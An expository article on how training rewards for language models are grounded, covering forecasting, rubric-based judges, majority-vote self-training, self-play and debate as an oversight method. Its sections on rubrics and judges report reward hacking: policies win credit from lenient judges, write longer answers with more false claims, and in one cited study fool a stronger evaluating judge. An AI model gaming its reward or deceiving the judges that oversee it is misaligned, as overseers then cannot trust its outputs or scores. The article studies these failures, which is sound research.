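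The policy can also look up betting odds. Copying a good market price earns nearly as much reward as working out the probability and takes far less effort. Han and colleagues allow these lookups because similar systems do, and they leave the effect on training for later research. A forecast copied from a market may be accurate, but it adds nothing to what traders already knew, and copying doesn't work on questions without a market.

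### AI and the best human forecasters

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In October 2025, the best language model still trailed superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the model on the institute's ForecastBench test. By July 2026, the institute had announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

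Good Judgment disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single forecasting round in 2024, so the institute needs a statistical adjustment to compare people with newer models. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' work, but that doesn't make its objection wrong.

ForecastBench takes some questions from databases and others from prediction markets, according to Epoch AI, and forecasters see the current price for the market questions. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters tested by August and found that none reliably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so the result is as much a reason to doubt what the market questions measure as to doubt the models.

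Direct competitions give similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

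The FutureEval contest is closer to a strict test, because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The summer difference was far from statistically significant, though individual professionals still took the top four places.

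These results provide little evidence about training on outcomes. Hindustan Times attributes much of the progress to larger general-purpose language models. The best systems add other techniques, such as combining models from several companies, buying paywalled data, and rerunning old questions to improve the instructions. Companies could do all of this without using a Brier score as a training reward.

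How much further forecasts can improve depends on how much of the remaining error is chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The post argues in response that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests unpredictable, and it gives about a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

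### One outcome per event

The outcome of a single forecasting question doesn't show what the right probability was. When the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 scores better than a forecast of 0.7 in seven cases out of ten. It takes about 84 independent questions of this kind for the average difference between the two forecasts' scores to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing 0.7 from 0.75 by the same standard takes more than 1,300 questions.

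AlphaGo Zero could average out luck over millions of games, but real events are limited in number and many aren't independent. One surprise election result can settle a hundred questions about seats, ministers and share prices. If the errors on 500 questions had an average correlation of only 0.05, the average score would be about as uncertain as one from 19 independent questions.

Forecasts about AI itself may show such linked errors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some experts see this as one large mistake that affected many questions, while others think the usual method of starting from historical frequencies doesn't suit the subject.

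Delay makes the shortage worse. FutureWorld uses only questions about the next day, and most questions in the 2026 experiment were settled within weeks. A model can complete many rounds of training on such questions, but a question about a policy's effects over twenty years gives only one result, after twenty years. Skill at short forecasts might carry over to long ones, but there is very little evidence either way because hardly anyone has waited long enough to check.

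People can also disagree about what happened. Even the question about how often Trump would say "Ukraine" requires somebody to decide whether "Ukrainian" counts and whether remarks before the official start are part of the press conference. *Future-as-Label* discards events that its resolver can't settle with confidence. This makes the remaining answers more reliable and steers training towards events that are easy to describe.

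### Questions that never resolve

To make a decision, people usually need to know what would happen under each choice. A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition is met, such as the chance that traffic falls by a tenth if the city introduces a congestion charge. If the city decides against the charge, the question has no result and the forecast earns no reward. The Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, but it tested the models available about a year before Astral Codex Ten described the work.

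A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. Cities may be more likely to introduce a charge when traffic is already growing, so traffic could be higher in cities with a charge even if every charge reduced it. The council needs to know what effect the charge would have, and no traffic count in one city can show that.

Forecasting Research Institute researchers are studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see the effect of the change. This works because the game's rules determine what happens next, as Go's do. Success in such a game may not carry over to real cities.

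No event can settle how to weigh the interests of the resident with asthma against those of the shopkeeper. A forecaster could predict how people will vote on the charge, but a vote records what people prefer, and the majority may be wrong about what is fair.

### Experiments in an automated laboratory

A laboratory can answer some of the causal questions that forecasting leaves open, because an experimenter can change one ingredient, keep everything else the same and compare the results. Silver and Sutton imagine agents that control a robotic arm, run their own experiments and learn from the results. A model would propose a batch of recipes, robots would prepare them, and instruments would measure the products. The model would use the measurements to choose the next batch.

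This resembles the loop in AlphaEvolve, except that each score uses materials and machine time and may take days. A laboratory can start again with a fresh sample and get a reward from an instrument, but it can't run millions of attempts cheaply. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug would still need trials that take far longer than a night, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. Simulations are quicker, and one of their examples uses a material's simulated strength as the reward, but that reward is grounded only as far as the simulator is accurate.

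Suppose a model is looking for a stronger glue and tests 1,000 recipes that are in fact equally strong. If each measurement has a random error of 5%, the best recipe will appear to be about 16% stronger than the rest by luck. Training that rewarded the highest reading would reinforce whatever reasoning happened to precede it. Making and measuring the winning recipe several more times would expose the mistake.

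Suppose one recipe really is stronger, and the model explains that a new ingredient forms extra bonds between molecules. The ingredient might instead work by slowing drying, which leaves fewer air bubbles. Both explanations predict the same measurement, so a reward for strength is the same whichever one the model gives, just as grading against an answer key rewards a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

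The difference matters when someone wants to use the glue on another material or in a colder room. Drying the original glue slowly, without the new ingredient, would help to tell the explanations apart. If the model had to give probabilities for the result beforehand, a proper scoring rule could reward the explanation that predicts better. But explanations that predict the same result for every experiment anyone runs would earn the same reward.

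## Rubrics, model judges and majority votes

Experts often assess an untested explanation by checking whether it covers the important points and avoids mistakes. A language model can do this for thousands of answers, but if it only gives each one a mark out of ten, people can't easily tell what the mark is based on. A *rubric* splits the judgment into weighted criteria, which people can read and correct before training starts.

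### From a medical question to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. During training, GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and decided which criteria each response met. The reward was

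r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. An answer key is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. GRPO then compared 16 responses to each question.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man in the first four hours of treatment for severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. The table shows shortened versions of the rubric's criteria, applied to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 units, calls the acidosis severe and recommends the full amount without a warning. Answer B recommends 150 units and explains why, but shows no calculation.

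| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower, safer dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs cautious treatment | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
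| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risks | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

Training on these marks would favour B, the safer answer. Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark out of ten. This worked slightly better overall, but it makes the reward harder to trace to particular criteria.

To find out what the rubric contributed, they trained models on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on another 1,000 prompts from it. All the models in the next table learned from a score out of ten.

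| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method significantly beats direct comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference adds 12. Expert knowledge therefore seems to matter about as much as the checklist format.

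In their main experiment, rubrics achieved relative gains over plain marks of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both assigned the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

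### When the judge misapplies a criterion

Two of the criteria that answer A fails have two parts, and A meets one part of each. It shows the calculation but doesn't note the safer dose, and it calls the acidosis severe but doesn't advise caution. If a lenient judge marks both criteria as met, A's reward rises to 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, which is more than B's 0.49. Training would then favour A, the dangerous answer, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

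Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often judges make such mistakes and what happens when a policy trains on them. Like Gunjal and colleagues, they work at Scale AI. They compared the judges with a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The table counts a verdict as wrong if it differs from the panel's majority, and gives wrong verdicts as shares of all criteria judged.

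| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Rubrics, model judges and majority votes all produce more false positives than false negatives, unlike rule-based answer checkers, which produce more false negatives. Some model judges can be led to accept empty answers.

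Mahmoud and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit and calculated what share of this credit all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

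The pattern was similar on HealthBench, where the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error were similar. In 36% of cases, the judge marked a criterion as met when the response met only part of it, as in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response never stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises this analysis for documenting failures without finding out what makes a judge vulnerable. It proposes giving judges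 known biases and studying how a policy comes to exploit them.

The panel can be wrong too. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with human experts on other medical and science answers, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Choosing models from three companies doesn't make their errors independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

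### A warning sign that needs no judge

Running three expensive models throughout training isn't practical for most developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when a policy has stopped improving. They show the policy the rubric C along with the question x, have it write an answer o, and then calculate how likely it would have been to write that answer without the rubric:

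Δ = average of [log π(o | x) − log π(o | x, C)].

Here π is the policy, and the log probabilities are averages per token. Δ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without being shown the criteria, what it would write if it were shown them.

With the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training and then levelled off or fell. The panel's scores peaked within 100 steps of that point, so stopping training when Δ peaked would have lost little. The training reward kept rising to the end, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop.

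In the same experiment, when the untrained model could see the medical criteria, the panel gave it a score of 0.75, higher than any trained version achieved without seeing them. The model could evidently already write most of what the criteria required, so training only had to make it do so without seeing them.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Suppose answer B also advised mixing the bicarbonate with calcium in the same drip, where the two can react to form solid particles. No criterion mentions this, so a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would still give B a reward of 0.49. The mistake is in the rubric, so a more accurate judge can't correct it.

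To measure this kind of error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

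This probably happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that required something to be present in the answer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or that something was absent. Listing the facts an answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also became 2.8 times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and they trained only one model in each setting.

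Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The rubrics caused most of the remaining loss, if the judgments the panel made without rubrics are right.

There is some reason to doubt those judgments. In the comparison without a rubric, the panel had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That rule is sensible, but it still specifies what counts as a good answer, and it penalizes the kind of answer that rubric training produces. The same policy improved from about 0.23 to 0.32 on HealthBench, but HealthBench also mostly rewards the presence of content, so it may miss the same flaws that the rubrics miss. Asking doctors which answers they would rather give a patient would be a better test.

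Adding more criteria about mistakes might help, but these are hard to write in advance. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics used in training included these "pitfall" criteria. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Mahmoud and colleagues propose updating rubrics during training as new mistakes appear, but they haven't tested this.

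When a program can detect some of the ways an answer might fail, designers can put stricter checks before the rubric. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* for a model that writes small web applications. An application earns 0 if its format is invalid or its code has errors, and 0.1 if its code is valid but it doesn't run. The rubric scores only the rest, from 0.2 to 1, so a broken application can't make up for its fault by including many of the requested features.

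Their judge also identifies the lines of code that probably caused each failure. If a response has a negative advantage, the update gives the tokens in those lines three times the normal weight. The trained model passed 41.25% of tasks on a benchmark of such applications, 14.4 points more than before reinforcement learning. But the judge reads the code instead of using the application, so it can misjudge what a user would see.

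### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Mathematical proofs fall between open-ended essays and questions with an answer key. A proof in ordinary prose is either valid or not, but there are many ways to write it, and translating it into Lean is difficult. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model trained to grade such proofs directly.

Its grader starts from human marks. Experts gave proofs a mark of 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the argument was sound but had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The grader writes a critique of each proof and then proposes a mark. If the expert's mark is s and the grader's is s′, its reward for accuracy is

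1 − |s′ − s|.

A grader that gives full marks to a proof the expert marked 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

As with any answer key, the grader can earn this reward by giving the right mark for the wrong reason. If the expert deducted half a mark for an unproved step, the grader could deduct the same half mark for an invented fault and still earn the full reward. DeepSeek therefore had experts assess the critiques too, and trained a second model on their assessments. This *meta-verifier* checks whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the mark, and its verdict became part of the grader's reward.

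The finished grader then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own work, and it received a higher reward for identifying a fault than for claiming that a faulty proof was correct. As its proofs improved, they became harder to mark, and DeepSeek needed new examples to update the grader. DeepSeek generated many critiques of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults they reported. In the last rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely.

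DeepSeek reports that the final model scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition and reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The human marks made this possible, but they cover only the earlier proofs. If the grader and the meta-verifier both miss a subtle error in a later proof, the automatic procedure will not reveal it, whereas Lean's kernel would reject the faulty step.

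### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A simpler approach uses no human marks. In *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which differs from AlphaProof's method of the same name, the policy answers a question many times and the most common answer serves as the answer key. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Since this needs only the questions, a model can train on the problems it will be tested on.

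Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four of the 30 problems to about twelve. Contamination may account for part of the rise, as it may for this model's gains on MATH-500.

Training on majority votes can work because a model often gives the right answer more frequently than any single wrong one. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the most common answer in a large sample will almost always be right, and training can raise the 30% towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, training pushes the model towards that answer instead.

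At the start of TTRL training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, suppose a model answers a question 64 times. The wrong answer 7 appears four times, the right answer 12 appears once, and the other 59 responses are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority answer is 7, yet 59 of the 64 rewards (92%) are correct, because those 59 responses are wrong and get 0. But only the four responses that answered 7 have a positive advantage (+3.87 each in GRPO, compared with −0.26 for all the others), so training would reinforce a wrong answer even though most of the rewards are correct.

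Longer training on larger sets of problems reveals a more serious weakness. According to Gupta and Joshi, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested several rewards based only on the model's own output, such as its confidence or its agreement with itself. All of them strengthened what the model already tended to do and eventually made it collapse, after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the rewards kept rising.

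This follows because the reward measures agreement among a policy's responses. A policy that answered 0 to every question would get the full reward each time. Once all the responses to a question agree, GRPO's advantages are zero, so training can't lead the policy back to the right answer.

Average scores can hide the damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, three models trained on their own agreement lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while their average accuracy with one attempt stayed level or rose. They had become more reliable on problems they already solved often and less able to solve the rest.

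A modest amount of outside checking prevents much of this. JURY-RL requires a Lean proof before it rewards the majority answer. In another experiment, providing correct answers to a carefully chosen 20% of the problems prevented the collapse, but providing them for a random 20% didn't help.

### Self-play without a score

Majority voting needs answers that a program can compare. Ten recommendations about a congestion charge could all differ in wording and detail, so none would have a majority. Developers usually score such responses with a *reward model*, a neural network trained on human choices between pairs of responses.

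*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reward model with self-play. A single Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model plays both the *challenger*, which writes requests, and the *solver*, which responds to them. The solver's reward is the reward model's score, and the challenger's is the negative of the solver's average score, so the challenger learns to write requests on which the solver scores poorly. After 1,500 steps, the challenger was asking for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

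The challenger and solver have no rules like Go's to determine who won, so their training depends on the reward model. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code clearly didn't help. Kuba and colleagues reduced the problem by having the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist and adding the rating to both sides' rewards.

GPT-4o judged the self-play model's answers better than the original model's 40.6% of the time. A model trained on requests from an existing dataset won 40.9% of the time, and the original model would win about a third of the time against itself because of ties. Self-play can apparently replace the dataset as a source of requests, at least for a small model, but something else still has to judge the responses.

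### Do open-ended tasks need their own verifier?

If reasoning learned from mathematics also improved advice and conversation, developers could train only on questions with answer keys and avoid judges. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by varying the prompts and the reward separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from one of three sources: competition mathematics, questions from the web on many subjects, or open-ended chat. The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a key, or from a reward model that scored responses without one. Chat prompts have no key, so no run combined them with a verifier.

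The table shows the main results in per cent. HumanEval tests coding. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares open-ended responses with those of another model.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME, 2024–2026 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
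| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved the model's mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, though training with a verifier helped a little more on the hardest problems, from the AIME. Training on mathematics with a verifier also made the model much better at open-ended tasks, but still far worse than the model trained on chat. More verifiable questions didn't close the gap, as General-Reasoner-4B trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts and scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

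Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise correct reasoning. Another explanation is that the base model could already do most of this mathematics, and many kinds of training elicit that ability. Training on only 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH-500 score to 76.4. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this explanation. After training on open-ended prompts with random rewards, Qwen2.5-3B scored 59.7 on the MATH benchmark, up from 54.0. With a reward model, it scored 59.6. On open-ended tasks, random rewards raised the average only from 9.6 to 11.0, while the reward model raised it to 28.8. With a 7-billion-parameter model, neither reward improved mathematics, but the reward model again greatly improved results on open-ended tasks.

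Open-ended quality therefore seems to need its own reward, one that depends on more than the final answer. It is less certain how much the responses improved, because models judged them, and a model judge may give high scores to the same features as a reward model. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9. It still beat the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, whose score fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model also wrote longer responses, but it kept its lead on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting. Tests with these judges can't rule out that training improved features that models reward but people don't need. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy trained against a judge that reasons before giving its verdict learned to write responses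 that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it.

A developer can combine the two kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues trained a model first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH-500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, better than with either kind of training alone. Its AlpacaEval score of 48.8 was lower than with chat training alone.

Programs can compute the reward for open-ended tasks during training, without a model to judge the responses. Jiang and colleagues turned good reference responses into simple rules. Before training, a language model picks out the key points of each reference and a few keywords for each point, and writes short programs that check features such as length and formatting. During training, a program looks for the keywords in the response. For each key point, it finds the longest sequence of keywords that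 appears in the same order in the reference and the response, then divides the length of that sequence by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. Repeating a keyword many times therefore lowers the score.

With Qwen2.5-7B, these rules led to an average of 39.8 on five open-ended benchmarks, compared with 37.3 for a reward model and 37.2 for a judge with rubrics. Simply imitating the same references reached 36.3, and imitating ten times as many reached 38.5, so the references probably explain much of the result. The rules also don't test what a sentence means, so a response that said "never give 150 units" would match the keyword "150 units" as well as one that recommended the dose. And because the rules reward responses for resembling an existing one, somebody would first have to write a recommendation on the congestion charge that was worth imitating.

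## Debate and other games designed to reward true answers

A judge who couldn't write a good recommendation on the congestion charge might still choose well between two, if each came from a model trained to expose the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models on such contests in *AI safety via debate*. Two copies of a model are given a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Only one copy can win, so each can gain by pointing out the other's errors.

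In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when neither side expects to change the judge's mind again. Neither debater has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same answer. The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether it is.

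### A debate judged by the rules of Go

A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good. But if another copy of AlphaZero makes the best reply it can find, and the two finish the game, the novice can count the score. Irving and colleagues therefore describe AlphaZero as a debater whose judge is the rules of Go. The value of the first move depends on every possible continuation, and a single game between strong players is evidence about all of them.

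That evidence can mislead when both copies overlook the same reply, as copies of KataGo did in self-play. A person also has to judge the debate, and that judgment can be wrong in ways that a count of stones at the end of a Go game can't.

### Disputing a count of primes

Irving and colleagues show how a debate can reduce a long calculation to one easy check. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 1,024. The answer is 172, but Alice says 173. The judge can add and can test whether a number is prime, but doesn't have time to test them all.

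Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half whose count he thinks is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Primes in it | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 172 | 173 |
| 513–1,024 | 75 | 76 |
| 513–768 | 38 | 39 |
| 513–640 | 18 | 19 |
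| … | … | … |
| 527 | 0 | 1 |

After ten splits, Alice has to claim that 527 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 17 × 31, and Bob wins. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 splits. If Alice had given the correct total and counts, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the results at the halfway point and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has to check only one step.

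### What the PSPACE theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues also state a general theorem. It replaces the human judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, such a judge can only check answers that come with a short proof, which limits it to NP. With a debate, Alice wins on question q if

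∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

She has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge accepts her case.

If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, optimal play settles every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes belongs to this class because a computer can test the numbers one by one and store only the running total. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves also belongs to it. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

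The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Both sides play perfectly, with no limit on how much they can compute.
- The question has a definite answer, and somebody has chosen a judging program that suits it.
- The judge runs that program without mistakes.
- Chance plays no part. In a traffic simulation with random drivers, Alice could choose events that are each plausible but together produce a result that would almost never happen.

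Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, and that a judgment that weighs many kinds of evidence may not reduce to a dispute about one of them. Judging the case for a congestion charge requires this kind of weighing.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the dispute about primes because he knew which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which he can't know this. Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that the claim is false, but no known method would find the factors in a reasonable time.

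Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can only guess which one, so he has a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and Alice then divides the range he chose into ten more. The debate almost certainly ends with the judge checking a number that isn't a factor, so Alice wins with a false claim.

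In this case, Bob could ask the judge to run the fast test. The *obfuscated arguments problem* is more serious when Bob disbelieves the conclusion for a reason he can't prove, such as long experience with similar problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally when people debated physics problems in experiments by Barnes (2020). The judge can't reject every long argument in which Bob suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest Bob could claim to suspect one in a sound argument.

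The theorem still holds, since debaters with unlimited computing power could find the factors. Real models can't, so researchers have looked for rules that let an honest debater win with limited computation.

### Replies to the objection

In *Doubly-efficient debate*, an earlier proposal by Brown-Cohen and others, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of splitting the problem into ever smaller parts. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses far more. This adds the assumption that the complete argument is short enough to write down. For a large piece of software, the argument would have to cover how and why every part works.

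*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why it may be impossible to turn a model's working into an argument humans can read, even when the model reaches its answer quickly. For example, if the argument's length grew with the cube of the number of steps in the model's computation, a 10,000-step computation would need a trillion-step argument.

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the splitting and changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice's reward in that last round is

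a(h − p),

where p is Bob's probability, h is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 otherwise, and a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she didn't object. Bob's reward is the negative of hers. If Bob says 0.9 and such claims are true nine times out of ten, Alice gains 0.1 nine times and loses 0.9 once by saying "too low", so on average she earns nothing.

In the example of the large number, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't gain from Bob's uncertainty. Her earlier rewards depend on how Bob's probability for a claim compares with his probabilities for its parts. She also gets a small reward at the start, which on average increases with how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

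Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice with computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win only under two added assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be *stable*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must satisfy

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

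for a fairly small number ρ. A finding that most studies of a drug support it, when two-thirds of them do, has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is compatible with certainty that one of them is wrong. The protocol is meant to reject fragile arguments, including correct ones, so its errors should mostly be false negatives.

The guarantees also have practical drawbacks. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after d levels of splitting, or 1/4,096 when ρ is 4 and d is 5, which could be hard to distinguish from noise during training. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version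 corrects it.

### Does debate help the judge?

Irving and colleagues first tested debate without language, using a program that judged images of handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to support different digits, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the players couldn't lie about the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one digit in advance. Without that commitment, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%.

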